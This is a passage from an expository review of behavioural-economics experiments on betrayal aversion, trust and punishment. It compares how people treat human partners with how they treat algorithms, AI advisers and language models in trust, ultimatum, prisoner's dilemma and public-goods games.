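The first two versions pay both people the same amounts, so the 22-percentage-point gap between them measures betrayal aversion. The last two differ only in whether somebody else gets money, and the gap between them is small enough to be due to chance. Ordinary dislike of risk accounts for the eight-point gap between the lottery and the 29% for a trustor who cares only about money.

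The thresholds also give a rough idea of how much people dislike betrayal. If the satisfaction from 15 points is 1 and from an unlucky 8 is 0, the certain 10 is worth 0.32, because people would swap it for a 32% chance of 15. If getting 8 through betrayal is worth −b, a trustor with a threshold of 0.54 is indifferent when 0.54 − 0.46b = 0.32, so b is about 0.48. Betrayal therefore lowers her satisfaction by almost half as much again as the drop from 15 to an unlucky 8. This is a net figure, since she may also enjoy having her trust honoured.

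Bohnet and colleagues added students from Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland and Turkey, for a total of 833 participants. Across the six countries, thresholds were 15 points higher when a person decided the outcome than when chance did. The gap was largest in Oman (25 points), followed by the United States (22), Turkey (16), Switzerland (11), China (9) and Brazil (8). The gaps in China and Brazil were not statistically significant, and the Swiss gap was significant only at the 10% level.

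### Not finding out

If betrayal hurts because people know about it, they should trust more when they will never find out whether they were betrayed. *What you don't know won't hurt you*, published in *Experimental Economics*, tested this idea. Aimone and Houser (2011) describe the procedure in *Beneficial Betrayal Aversion*. The trustor could split $10 evenly or trust the trustee. If she trusted him, the sum became $30, and he chose either $15 for each of them or $28 for himself and $2 for her.

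In the ordinary game, 65.4% of trustors trusted. In a second version, a computer paid each trustor according to a random draw from the choices of all the trustees in the session. The odds and payoffs were the same, and each trustee still received what he had chosen for himself, but the trustor never learned what her own trustee had chosen. In this version, 92% took the risk. In a third version, trustors could pick either form of payment, and all of them took the risk.

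In this experiment, the trustor does her counterpart the same favour by trusting him whether or not she can learn if he betrayed her. Generosity, or a wish to avoid snubbing him, therefore cannot explain why she holds back when she might find out. The computer only draws lots, so the experiment does not test what people fear from an algorithm, only what they fear from other people.

### Trusting against the odds

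Fetchenhauer and Dunning found nearly the reverse of betrayal aversion. They asked 77 students at Cornell University to play the trustee, who could keep $20 or return $10 of it. The researchers then sorted most of these trustees into one group in which 80% had returned the money and another in which 46% had. This let them tell trustors the true odds.

Each of the 75 trustors in these two groups had $5. They decided whether to hand it to a particular trustee, identified by a code number, and separately whether to bet it on a draw from an urn with the same chance of getting $10. They all knew that only one of the two decisions would count.

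| Chance of getting $10 | Trusted the person | Bet on the urn |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70.0% | 77.5% |
| 46% | 54.3% | 28.6% |

At a 46% chance of success, risking the $5 returns $4.60 on average, so a trustor who cares only about money should keep it. Most kept it when a draw from an urn determined the outcome, but a majority trusted a person at the same odds. At 80%, the rates of betting and trusting did not differ significantly. The odds affected betting much more than trusting.

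Fetchenhauer and Dunning think that people dislike being betrayed but dislike openly distrusting someone even more. On this view, the two research teams put people in different positions. Someone naming a threshold is still setting her terms for trusting anybody, whereas someone already paired with a particular person has to accept or refuse that person, and refusing feels like an insult. In another of Fetchenhauer and Dunning's experiments, over 60% of trustors handed over their money when they already had a partner, compared with about 35% when they would get a partner only if they chose to trust.

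The payoffs also differed. Bohnet and Zeckhauser's trustee got 10 points even if the trustor played safe, whereas Fetchenhauer and Dunning's got nothing, so refusing to trust him was also ungenerous. The evidence they cite gives little support to generosity as the explanation. In one study, 57% of participants trusted a person with €5, while only 25% bet it on a coin flip. Only 28% took the bet when the coin flip also paid another participant what a trustee would have received.

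The wish not to insult anyone would reconcile these results with the experiment on not finding out. In that experiment, a trustor who accepts a random draw still entrusts her counterpart with the $30, so she avoids learning of a betrayal without showing distrust. A bet on an urn involves no one she could insult or who could betray her. Whether people trust more or less than they gamble would then depend on whether the wish not to insult or the fear of betrayal is stronger in a given set-up.

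Betrayal aversion may matter little between strangers. In *The Relationship between Interpersonal Trust and Non-Social Risky Decisions*, Fetchenhauer, Ehlebracht and colleagues (2019) varied the payoffs of trust games and lotteries in two laboratory studies with 839 participants, and did not find that betrayal aversion guided decisions. Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, in *Trust versus Rationality*, argue that trust in these games comes more from a social norm than from self-interest.

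### Odds that nobody has stated

A trustor rarely knows how likely a stranger is to honour her trust, and many people dislike unknown odds in themselves, which economists call ambiguity aversion. Bohnet and Zeckhauser's method should make this aversion irrelevant, because the trustor names the lowest odds she would accept. Li, Turmunkh and Wakker dispute this in *Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion* (2020).

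Li and colleagues object that the method works only for someone who treats every possible share of honest trustees as a separate decision. A real participant commits to a single number without knowing the true share. She probably thinks about the gamble as a whole, asking how likely she is to end up with 15, 10 or 8. If so, her guess about the share and her discomfort at having to guess can both affect the number she writes. She may well guess differently about a roomful of people in the trust game than about a number on a slip of paper, in an envelope pinned to the blackboard, in the risky dictator game. Li and colleagues construct numerical examples in which people without any betrayal aversion produce the gap that Bohnet and Zeckhauser observed.

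In their own experiment, Li and colleagues measured attitudes to ambiguity directly. They found what known chance of winning a prize each participant considered as good as a bet on an uncertain event, such as a trustee being honest, and then did the same for the opposite event. The two chances add up to 100% for someone who doesn't mind ambiguity and to less for someone who does, for example 40% and 40%.

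Li and colleagues compared bets on nature, on another person's choice when no betrayal was possible, and on a trustee. They found no extra aversion to betting on the trustee. But participants responded less to differences in the likelihood of a good outcome when a trustee was involved, so they preferred to bet on nature when that outcome was likely and on a trustee when it was unlikely.

Fetchenhauer and Dunning's table roughly fits that pattern. Participants bet somewhat more often than they trusted at 80%, and trusted far more often than they bet at 46%. Ambiguity in the strict sense cannot be the reason, because the researchers told participants the odds. Perhaps people find odds harder to apply to a person than to an urn.

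### Machines with the same odds as people

*Rage Against the Machine or Humans?* (Delle Foglie, Papa and Spagnolo, 2025) addresses the ambiguity objection. Trustors faced either a person or a machine that made choices with the same probabilities as people. The researchers checked that replacing the person with the machine affected neither attitudes to ambiguity nor beliefs about how others would behave. Ambiguity attitudes did influence trust, but trustors still trusted humans less than the machine after the researchers controlled for these attitudes and beliefs.

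Delle Foglie and colleagues also used software to infer trustors' emotions from their facial expressions as they decided. It registered more anger when the trustee was human than when it was a machine. Since nobody had yet betrayed anyone, the anger must have come from the prospect of betrayal. This evidence is indirect, because the software classifies facial movements and does not identify the cause of the anger. Because the machine only copied human odds, the result is also better evidence of betrayal aversion between people than of how people would treat an AI system.

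A Japanese experiment came closer to that question and found no difference. Takagi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Algorithm Aversion and Betrayal Aversion on Trust in AI*, had 284 participants state thresholds for four kinds of trustee:

- a person who chose deliberately
- an AI that decided by algorithm
- a person who decided at random
- an AI that decided at random

Participants also stated a threshold for a lottery with the same structure. Neither the type of trustee nor its ability to choose affected trust, and participants trusted all four trustees more readily than they gambled on the lottery.

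This result does not fit Bohnet and Zeckhauser's account, which predicts a higher threshold for the deliberate person than for the lottery. Fetchenhauer and Dunning expected a threshold question to elicit betrayal aversion, but here people showed extra trust. The wish to avoid insulting someone does not easily explain why people also preferred a randomising AI to a lottery. Takagi and colleagues suggest that people are overconfident about cooperation and about algorithms. A simpler possibility is that describing a gamble as a trust game makes people more willing to take it, whatever fills the trustee's role.

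Schniter, Shields and Sznycer (2018), in *Trust in Humans and Robots*, examined people's behavior and feelings separately. Trustors could send any part of $10 to one of three trustees, and the experimenter tripled the amount sent. The first trustee was a person. The second was a robot, a program that returned money as people had in earlier games. The third was the same robot, but a person received the money it kept.

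Trustors sent similar amounts in all three cases. This is surprising if, as Cox's experiments suggest, generosity accounts for more than half of what people send, because the second trustee, a robot with no human beneficiary, gave them nobody to be generous to. Perhaps they were less generous towards this robot but also less afraid of betrayal, and the two effects cancelled out. If so, they should have sent the most to the robot with a human beneficiary, because the beneficiary was a person they could be generous to but who could not choose to betray them, yet they sent it about the same amount as the others.

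Schniter and colleagues distinguished social emotions (anger, gratitude, guilt and pride) from contentment and frustration, which depend on one's own success. They reasoned that losing money should be equally frustrating whoever caused it, whereas guilt at sending little, or anger at getting nothing back, needs a person on the other side. As they expected, social emotions varied with the kind of trustee, but contentment and frustration did not. People can therefore feel differently about being let down by a machine without acting differently beforehand, at least in a single round. This finding doesn't show how they act afterwards, including whether they pay to retaliate.

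### An adviser with a reason to cheat

These games are short and abstract. In the doctoral dissertation *A Jagged Little Pill*, Kormylo (2023) studied a financial adviser who earns more when the client invests more often. Kormylo and colleagues later published the work in *Management Science* as *Till Tech Do Us Part* (2025). The editors' *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* calls it the first direct test of betrayal aversion towards algorithms.

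In the main experiment, Kormylo recruited 275 people online to join a video call and play 40 paid rounds of an investment game. In each round, they either decided how much to put into a risky asset or let an adviser decide. The market was in a good or a bad state, with a 35% chance of switching each round. The adviser followed a rule that estimated the current state from past price changes. In a pilot test, this rule earned 65% more than volunteers did on their own, so it usually paid to delegate.

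Some participants had an algorithm as their adviser, and the others had Brandon, a business student whom the experimenter introduced as trained in the task. Brandon submitted the algorithm's recommendations, which kept the advice identical without deceiving anyone. Nobody received a warning in the first ten rounds, and the two groups used their advisers about equally, 55.6% of the time for Brandon and 56.9% for the algorithm.

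Before the remaining 30 rounds, a third of the participants read a betrayal warning. It said that the adviser's earnings depended on how often he (or it) invested, so he would occasionally over-invest on purpose. Another third read that the adviser occasionally made accidental errors that lost money, and the rest read no warning. The warning about accidental errors serves as a control, because participants worried only about bad advice should be put off by it too.

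| Warning | Used the human adviser | Used the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1% | 40.6% |
| Accidental errors | 45.2% | 48.9% |
| Betrayal | 29.1% | 46.2% |

The betrayal warning cut use of the human adviser by 16 percentage points, or more than a third. The warning about errors had no effect on it. Use of the algorithm was slightly higher after a betrayal warning than without one, though that could be chance.

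The fall for the human adviser is statistically significant. The evidence that the warning's effect differed between the two advisers is somewhat weaker. The two effects differ by about 21 points, which is significant at the usual 5% level. Adjusting for participants' gender, education, investment experience and similar characteristics reduces the difference to 18 points, which is significant only at the 10% level.

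The estimates imply that the warning reduced use of the algorithm by less than one point over the next ten rounds, compared with about 15 points for the human adviser. A graph of the rounds does show an early dip for the algorithm, and Kormylo suggests that people also feared betrayal by it at first and then got over it. Any such fear must have been brief, while the aversion to the human adviser lasted through all 30 rounds.

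Avoiding a good adviser costs money. Among participants with a human adviser, those who had read the betrayal warning earned $2.15 less on average than the unwarned group, which earned $10.29. This is the 20% loss reported in the published abstract. The estimate is uncertain (p = 0.072). The group that read about accidental errors used the adviser as often as the unwarned group but still earned $1.50 less, so luck in the market could account for part of the loss in both groups.

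Exit questions support the idea that the warning affected participants' feelings. With the human adviser, participants who had read the betrayal warning agreed more strongly that they were worried about being misled and that they would feel betrayed by a loss. Agreement with the statement about betrayal rose by about 0.8 on a five-point scale with the human adviser but did not rise with the algorithm.

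### The second sample, and what the adviser looked like

Kormylo repeated a shorter version of the experiment with 123 students, a different human adviser and no warning about errors. The laboratory that recruited the students forbids deception, which gave them more reason to believe the instructions. Use of the human adviser fell from about 42% to 30% after a betrayal warning, while use of the algorithm rose from about 31% to 38%. Neither change is significant on its own at the 5% level, but the difference between them is (p = 0.026). Students with a human adviser earned $2.13 less after the warning, a statistically significant drop.

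The pattern held in a second population, but both experiments share a weakness. The human adviser had a name, Brandon, wore professional clothes and appeared on the video call, and participants saw a clip of him in every round while they waited. The algorithm was a moving graphic that nobody introduced. Kormylo notes that contact with the adviser may have increased trust and with it the fear of betrayal. To separate the effect of this contact from the effect of the adviser being human, a researcher would need an algorithm with a face and a voice, or a human adviser whom participants never see.

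The warnings may also have changed how often participants expected each adviser to fail, since neither gave a rate beyond "occasionally". A participant could reasonably suspect that a man who profits from over-investing does it more often than he admits, while assuming that a program does it at a fixed rate, and so avoid the human adviser out of prudence. Bohnet and Zeckhauser ask for a threshold to keep such suspicions out of the measurement, and Kormylo's design has no equivalent. The wording also differed, since Brandon himself received the extra pay while the algorithm was "designed to earn revenue" for someone unnamed.

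Whatever the mechanism, disclosing the same conflict of interest drove people away from a human adviser but not from an algorithm, which matters for firms that profit from such conflicts. When no conflict is disclosed, a human can make advice more attractive. In a field experiment by Yang and colleagues, as summarised by the special issue's editors, involving a human adviser made clients more willing to follow an AI system's investment advice, especially on riskier investments, although the advice was no better.

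People may also feel betrayed by objects. *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task* notes that researchers disagree about whether betrayal requires an intention. In a survey experiment by Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff, participants chose between two airbags. The first left drivers with a 2% risk of dying in a serious crash. The second carried a 1% risk, plus a 0.01% risk that the airbag itself would kill a driver who would otherwise have survived. Only 32.6% of participants chose the second airbag, although it was safer. The rest seem to have objected to a protective device that can cause the harm it is meant to prevent. An algorithm that guards someone's health or home might provoke the same reaction, even if one that manages a few dollars does not.

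### How fear of betrayal can help a group

Betrayal aversion seems purely harmful, since it makes people turn down profitable deals. In Aimone and Houser's trust game, 66.3% of trustees betrayed their partners, but because the money tripled, trusting still earned $6.38 on average, against $5 for playing safe. A population that did not mind betrayal would have taken the risk and earned more.

Aimone and Houser suspected that trustees behave better when they know that betrayal hurts. In their earlier sessions, trustees did not know that a random draw would keep some trustors from learning what their trustee had chosen. In a new version, everyone heard both sets of instructions, so each trustee knew that their trustor would never learn of their choice. The betrayal rate rose from 66.3% to 85.3%. Trusting now earned $3.91 on average, less than playing safe, and the share of trustors who took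 the risk fell from 92% to 58.8%.

On this interpretation, the trustors' dislike of betrayal had protected them. Some trustees returned money because they did not want to hurt someone, and they kept it once nobody would feel betrayed. Trustors expected this and trusted less, so the group lost deals that would have benefited both sides.

Another explanation fits the figures about as well. In the new version, the trustee also knew that his decision would go into a pool and that any money he returned would probably reach a stranger. Being unable to repay the person who had trusted him would by itself weaken his wish to reciprocate. The two explanations are hard to separate because the random draw that hides the betrayal also redirects the money he returns.

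A follow-up, *Harnessing the Benefits of Betrayal Aversion*, describes a possible compromise in which trustors can spare themselves pain by choosing not to learn whether they were betrayed. Trustees still have a reason to behave well, because they cannot count on their own trustor to make that choice.

This benefit depends on the trustee being reluctant to hurt people. A program that sets how much to return has no such reluctance unless its developers build in something like it. If users are also less afraid of being betrayed by a program, as Kormylo's participants seem to have been, they will keep trusting it at odds that would make them wary of a person.

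## Ultimatum games and the punishment of machines

A trustor who fears betrayal can protect herself by keeping her money. Once a partner has behaved badly, she can only retaliate, and many people will pay to do so.

In the ultimatum game, a responder who punishes the proposer by rejecting an 8–2 split of $10 gives up $2 to take $8 from him. The punishment costs her 25 cents for each dollar he loses, and in a single round she gets nothing back.

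Whether people will reject a machine's low offers depends on why they reject each other's. A responder may dislike unequal outcomes and prefer 0–0 to 8–2 no matter who chose the split. She may be responding to intent and punishing a proposer who could have offered half but chose not to. Or she may want to deter the proposer, giving up $2 now so that he offers more next time. The table shows what a responder with only one of these motives would do with the 8–2 offer.

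| Version of the game | Dislikes inequality | Punishes intent | Wants to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two will play again | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| One anonymous round | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| One round; a random device sets the split | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| One round; the proposer keeps his $8 whatever she does | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

Economists call the last version the impunity game. A responder who rejects an offer gives up her own $2 but does not change the proposer's payoff, so a rejection can only express anger or self-respect. In *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, participants rejected 33.3% of unfair offers in the ordinary game and 6.5% in the impunity game. Proposers did not know which game they were playing, so their intentions cannot explain the difference. Most responders who reject an offer apparently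 want to affect the proposer's payoff, though they may also feel angrier in a game where rejecting costs the proposer money.

The experiment by von Schenk and colleagues can be used to estimate how strongly people dislike inequality. Besides β, their model has a separate weight, α, for the partner's payoff when a participant is behind. A participant offered the smaller share of an 8–2 split gets a satisfaction of 2(1 − α) + 8α, or 2 + 6α, from accepting and zero from rejecting. She rejects only if α is below −1/3, which means she would pay more than 25 pence to destroy £1 of her partner's money. The average estimate with human partners was −0.07, equivalent to paying about 6 pence. With machines, the estimates ranged from −0.12 to 0.04.

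On these figures, an average participant would accept the 8–2 split from either a person or a machine. Some people must dislike being behind far more than the average participant does, and they may account for many of the rejections. But this dislike was about equally strong towards people and machines, so if it were the only motive, responders should reject a machine's low offers about as often as a person's.

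### When a computer makes the offer

Experimenters can remove intent by taking the decision away from the proposer. In Sally Blount's 1995 experiment, responders would accept less when a random device set the split than when a person who stood to gain set it. Another participant still collected the rest of the money, so the outcome was just as unequal, which suggests that responders were reacting to intent.

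Alan Sanfey and colleagues used computers as proposers in a well-known 2003 study. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) reports that responders in the study reacted more strongly to low offers from people than from computers. Sanfey's team argued that a computer's low offer is less insulting because the computer has no intentions.

In *Money talks*, 28 participants received offers of 50% or 20% of the money. They rejected 34% of the offers from people and 18% of those from computers. They rejected only 5% of the equal splits, so most of the gap must come from the unfair offers. If that 5% rate was the same for people and computers, participants must have rejected about 63% of the unfair offers from people and 31% of those from computers.

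Participants also rejected unfair offers more often when punishment cost them less, turning down 56% when little money was at stake and 38% when there was more.

These figures suggest that responders punish about half as much when the proposer is a computer. *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability* makes the stronger claim that the usual pattern of rejections appears only when responders believe they face a human. That is hard to reconcile with responders rejecting around 31% of a computer's unfair offers.

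The computer's lack of intent may not explain the whole drop in rejections. If nobody collects the computer's $8, a responder who accepts $2 does not end up with less than another person. A computer proposer can therefore remove both the insult and the inequality between people, whereas Blount's random device removed only the insult.

*Agency matters! Social preferences in the three-person ultimatum game* added a third player who received a share but made no decisions, and found no overall difference in how often responders accepted offers from computers (53%) and from people (52%). Responders almost always refused offers that were unfair to both themselves and the third player, whoever made them. The largest gap was for offers that were fair to the responder but unfair to the third player, where the median acceptance rate was 67% for computers and 52% for people, but individual rates varied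 so widely that this gap may mean little.

### Offers from AI

Recent experiments disagree about whether people reject offers from AI proposers more or less often than offers from humans. In *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026), 626 responders were each offered 10 cents out of a dollar. Some were told the proposer was another participant, and the others were told it was a recently developed AI. Responders rejected the offer 62.5% of the time in the first group and 50.8% in the second. The AI label reduced rejections by a little under a fifth, much less than the older comparison would suggest.

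The paper's explanation is that people see AI as driven by reason and respond by reasoning more calmly themselves. Participants did rate the AI proposer as more rational than the human one, but only after deciding, so some may have been justifying their choice. The acceptance rates would be the same if participants instead believed that the AI meant no harm. The paper also notes that people who dislike unequal outcomes would reject a low offer from any proposer, which could explain why about half still refused.

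In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had 78 people in Osaka bargain over 100 points in March 2026. Some played against each other and others against GPT-5.4, an OpenAI language model. In one of the two AI conditions, the instructions said the AI's points would not count towards anyone's pay. In the other, the AI's points could determine another participant's pay.

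| Partner | Average first offer by a person to this partner | Unfair first offers people accepted from it |
|---|---|---|
| Another participant | 41.7 | 85.3% |
| AI; nobody is paid | 38.2 | 86.0% |
| AI; a participant may be paid | 38.3 | 97.6% |

People offered the AI less than they offered each other, but they accepted unfair offers (those below 50 points) from the AI and from people at nearly the same rate. In this game, a responder who rejected the first offer could make a counteroffer, but by then her points were worth only 40% of their original value and the first proposer's were worth 60%.

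The AI nearly always opened by offering 40 points. A responder could not earn more by rejecting this, because even all 100 points would be worth only 40 in the next stage. When nobody was paid the AI's points, the 18 responders asked for about 81 points on average in the counteroffers that followed their rejections, worth 32. If the AI agreed, they would end up about eight points worse off than if they had accepted 40, and the AI's payoff would fall from 60 to about 12. Unless the responders had miscalculated, these rejections were costly punishment of a program whose loss affected nobody.

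When the AI's points could be paid to another participant, responders rejected only three unfair offers. Responders who hate earning less than another person should have rejected more often, because a person could now benefit from the AI's larger share. They seem to have cared more about not taking money from a bystander. The evidence is limited because the decisions in each condition came from only 26 people, and a few people who rejected repeatedly could account for much of the difference between conditions. The instructions also told participants only that their own pay might depend on an AI's earnings, so they had to infer that other participants' pay might too.

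Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues, in *Ultimatum Bargaining*, likewise found that people generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike. It made little difference whether the algorithm imitated people or maximised its gains, or whether it was explained to participants. But participants were more willing to give up money when the algorithm's earnings benefited a human.

*Inequity Aversion Toward AI Counterparts* (Borthakur, Diep and Plaks, 2025) found the reverse of the classic result that people reject unfair offers more often from humans than from machines. Over 21 rounds, participants rejected disadvantageous offers more often, and felt worse about them, when they came from an AI rather than a person. They were also more willing to accept an unfairly large share from the AI.

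Deterrence might explain some of this, since a rejection in an early round can influence later offers. In three experiments reported in *Do people think fast or slow when training AI*, some participants knew that their decisions would train an AI to respond to proposals in a follow-up session, in some cases their own proposals. A selfish trainer would accept low offers, both for the money and to teach the AI to do the same, but participants rejected unfair offers even though this could work against them later. People can deter a human partner too, however, so deterrence explains Borthakur and colleagues' result only if participants thought the AI would be easier to influence or needed more correction.

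The experiments differ in the number of rounds, the size of the offers and what participants knew about the machine's earnings, so it is too early to conclude that people have become harsher towards machines. When ChatGPT made one-shot offers for a real person, the lowest offer responders would accept barely changed. But it now looks doubtful that people readily forgive a machine's low offers. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that offers from today's AI may provoke an emotional reaction that offers from simple computers did not.

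People may also pay to avoid an AI before it has made an offer. Fu and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by Erlei and colleagues in which many responders preferred a human opponent even when it cost them money. They may have expected worse terms from the AI or disliked bargaining with it, but they cannot have been punishing a bad offer, because none had been made.

### Retaliation in the prisoner's dilemma

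In a prisoner's dilemma with several rounds, a player can answer one defection with another. Neto, Antunes and colleagues (2020), in *Oxytocin and vasopressin modulation of prisoner's dilemma strategies*, examined how 304 young adults did this. After inhaling oxytocin, vasopressin or a placebo, each participant played what they believed were 30 rounds with someone they had briefly met and 30 with a computer.

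In fact, the same program played both partners. The participant moved first in each round. The program cooperated after 67% of cooperative moves and defected after 90% of defections. Any difference between the two sets of rounds therefore comes from how the partners were labeled.

The researchers then identified which of four strategies best matched each participant's choices: always cooperating, always defecting, tit for tat, or a more forgiving version that retaliates only after two defections in a row. When participants played with the supposed human, tit for tat was 3 times as common as always cooperating, compared with 1.6 times when they played with the computer. Among participants given the placebo, the two strategies were almost equally common with the computer.

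Retaliation was cheap in this game. Each player earned $2 if both cooperated and $1 if both defected, while a lone defector earned $3 and a lone cooperator nothing. Given how the program played, a participant who cooperated earned an average of $1.34 a round and her partner $2.33. If she defected, she averaged $1.20 and her partner $0.90. Defecting in retaliation therefore cost her 14 cents and her partner $1.43 on average. Participants did not know the program's odds of cooperating, but they could have noticed that defecting earned them less.

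Neto and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. People may not think a computer acts intentionally, so they don't see its defection as a breach of trust and have no reason for revenge. Or they may think it cannot learn, so retaliating would not improve its behaviour.

With the computer, tit for tat became 47% less common relative to unconditional cooperation and 42% less common relative to unconditional defection. Someone who sees no ill will in a defection has a reason to forgive it and keep cooperating. Someone who thinks the computer ignores her moves has a selfish reason to defect every time, because defecting then earns her a dollar more whatever the computer does. Some participants may therefore have been forgiving, while others treated the computer as something they could not influence. A better test would tell some participants that the computer learns from their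 moves and tell others that it does not.

### Anger at a language model

People may see a language model as having intentions and being able to learn. *When Trust Collides* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared how people played against a language model and against a rule-based program, which follows instructions written in advance. Thirty people aged 18 to 29 played three prisoner's dilemmas of 50 rounds each. The researchers described one opponent as a person, one as a rule-based program and one as a language model, but GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2024, made the decisions for all three.

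Afterwards, 83.3% of participants said they would morally condemn the language model more strongly than the other machine for betraying them. Some said its fluent language made its betrayals seem deliberate. Others had expected more of such a capable system or distrusted it because they could not predict it.

Interviews support this finding. One participant said of the rule-based program, "I don't feel anything; it's just the fixed choices of code." Another was very angry that the language model had defected in the final round. Participants also thought the model might learn from them. One hesitated to defect in case it labelled them as someone who betrays, and another hoped to make a good impression and "cultivate a cooperative LLM agent".

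The 83.3% amounts to 25 people, with a margin of error from about 66% to 93%. Participants had to choose which of the two machines they condemned and could not answer "neither". Choosing also cost them no money, so the result does not show that they would give up money to punish the model.

Participants' behaviour in the games showed little sign of harsher treatment. They cooperated in 47.7% of rounds with the supposed language model, 47.5% with the supposed rule-based program and 54.0% with the supposed human. Men cooperated more with the language model and women with the rule-based program, differences that largely cancel out in the averages, but there were only 15 men and 15 women. Most participants (86.7%) said they had punished or rewarded the language model more often than the rule-based program. That could be true even with equal cooperation rates, because extra rewards and extra punishments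 can offset each other. To learn whether the condemnation leads to punishment, researchers could let players spend some of their own points to reduce the opponent's score after a defection.

### Whom people want to punish

A machine has no money to lose, so a financial penalty has to fall on a person or company behind it. The evidence is clearest for users. In *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior* (2025), evaluators could punish people who had behaved selfishly, some of them after receiving advice from an AI or a person. Compared with when there was no advice, evaluators punished selfish behaviour less if the advice had been selfish and more if it had been generous. They considered people who followed selfish advice more responsible when it came from an AI than when it came from a person, but punished both equally.

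Niszczota and Antoniou studied users who hand over the whole decision. They asked participants to rate how socially appropriate various choices were and paid a bonus for matching the most common answer. The ratings therefore measure what people believe others approve of, which may differ from what they would do themselves.

In the first experiment, 1,153 people in the United Kingdom rated the appropriateness of different ways to divide £10 with someone who could not refuse. They rated an equal split highest whether a person or a language model acting for that person chose it. But they rated every split that favoured the giver lower when the model chose it. For giving away £4, the rating was about 0.2 lower on a scale from −1 to 1.

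The second experiment asked 1,505 people in the United States how appropriate it is to reject offers in the ultimatum game. They considered it no more appropriate to reject a low offer from a language model than one from a person. They did consider it more appropriate to reject a model's offer than a person's when the offer was more than half the money, and the abstract's general claim that rejecting machines' offers is more appropriate is based on this result. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people object when a model gives away too much of its user's money. They also infer that disapproval of a model's low offers does not extend to punishing the person who delegated the decision.

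Participants rated a language model's decision to punish a person by rejecting their offer about as appropriate as the same decision by a human responder.

There is less evidence about whether people want to punish a machine's developers. Some people Jiang and colleagues interviewed attributed the rule-based program's defections to its programmers, but this seems to have calmed them more than it turned them against the programmers. None of these experiments let a wronged player choose between reducing the user's earnings, reducing the developer's earnings and shutting the machine down.

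When people blame a machine less for unfairness, they may not blame anyone else more. *AI-induced indifference* reports four experiments with 2,425 participants, some of whom received an unfair share of money from an AI and others from a person. In the first experiment, participants could then pay to punish a different person for behaving unfairly in an unrelated decision. Those whom the AI had treated unfairly were less likely to do so. Later experiments suggest that this happened because people blamed the AI less than they blamed a human for the same unfairness, which weakened their wish to punish later injustice, even by a human.

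## Public-goods games in mixed groups of people and machines

In a two-player game, someone who keeps money from a machine may not be taking it from any person. In a group with a common pot, she cannot withhold money from the machine alone, because whatever she keeps also reduces what the other people in the group receive.

Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, used a public-goods game in which three people and one machine each had 100 tokens a round and decided how many to put into a shared pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four players. Participants typically gave around 40 tokens.

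| Machine contributes | Pot after multiplying | Each person ends with | Machine ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 105 | 145 |
| 40 | 240 | 120 | 120 |
| 100 | 330 | 142.5 | 82.5 |

Compared with a machine that contributes 40 tokens like everyone else, a free-riding machine lowers each person's earnings by 15 tokens and raises its own by 25. A machine that contributes everything raises each person's earnings by 22.5 tokens and lowers its own by 37.5.

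Each token a person contributes pays 0.375 tokens to every player, including the machine. If nobody collects the machine's earnings, the three people together get back 1.125 tokens for each one they give, so contributing still leaves them slightly better off as a group. With two machines and two people, the people would get back only 0.75 tokens, so as a group they would do better by giving nothing, unless their contributions led the machines to give more.

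### One machine among three people

Mutzner and colleagues ran this game online for ten rounds, with 236 people in the final sample. The fourth player was always a program, but the researchers told some groups that it was a person and others that it was an AI. Depending on the group, the program gave everything, gave nothing or matched the group's average from the previous round. Participants did not know which strategy it used. After each round they saw the group's total and their own payoff, but not what any other player had given.

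People did not contribute detectably less when the fourth player had an AI label, although the researchers had expected them to. Under both labels, contributions gradually fell from about 40 to 50 tokens to between 30 and 40. The estimated average was 0.4 tokens lower with the AI label, with a 90% confidence interval from 3.75 lower to 2.95 higher. Participants' contributions depended on what they had given in the previous round and on what the rest of the group had given. The tendency to follow the group was about equally strong under both labels.

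The researchers used an equivalence test to rule out a label effect of more than 5 tokens. That is 5% of what each player had to spend but about an eighth of what people typically gave, so a modest machine penalty remains possible. The researchers had not preregistered this test. Their statistical model also accounts for differences between individuals but not between groups, even though group members reacted to each other for ten rounds, so the interval is probably somewhat too narrow.

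A bigger limitation is that participants saw only group totals. Suppose a participant gives 40 tokens and learns that the group gave 160. The other 120 could be 40 from each of the other three players, 60 from each of the two people and nothing from the machine, or 10 from each person and 100 from the machine. She cannot tell whether the machine is the most or least generous member. If she suspects it of free-riding, she can only respond by giving less, and two thirds of the loss to others falls on people.

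The program's strategy made little difference either. Average contributions largely overlapped between groups where the program gave nothing and groups where it gave everything. If participants did not noticeably react to whether the machine gave 0 or 100 tokens, they were unlikely to react to its label. Mutzner and colleagues call the equivalence "bounded" because they expect it to depend on the feedback participants receive, and they suggest repeating the experiment with individual contributions shown.

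### Three partners who seem to be machines

In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) had 1,988 people in the United States play 20 rounds in groups of four. Each player received 20 points per round, and the pot grew by a factor of 1.6. Every player was a person, but in some groups the researchers led participants to believe that all their partners were machines by describing them as "computer programs that make decisions".

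The groups also differed in whether players saw only the total contributed or each player's contribution. In three further versions, players who had seen each contribution could then respond to individual partners, by rewarding them in one version, punishing them in another, and choosing between the two in the third.

| What players could see and do | How much less people gave with supposed machines, in points out of 20 (95% interval) |
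|---|---|
| See the total only | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| See each contribution | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| See each contribution and reward | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| See each contribution and punish | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| See each contribution and reward or punish | −1.5 to 2.3 |

The "machines" were played by people, so they behaved in a human way, but how much they contributed could still vary. All four members of such a group believed they were playing with machines. If each gave a little less at the start, each then saw low contributions and had a reason to give even less. Some of the gap may therefore be a reaction to the other members' low contributions. Some may also arise because participants assumed that nobody would collect the machines' earnings.

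### Rewards and punishments

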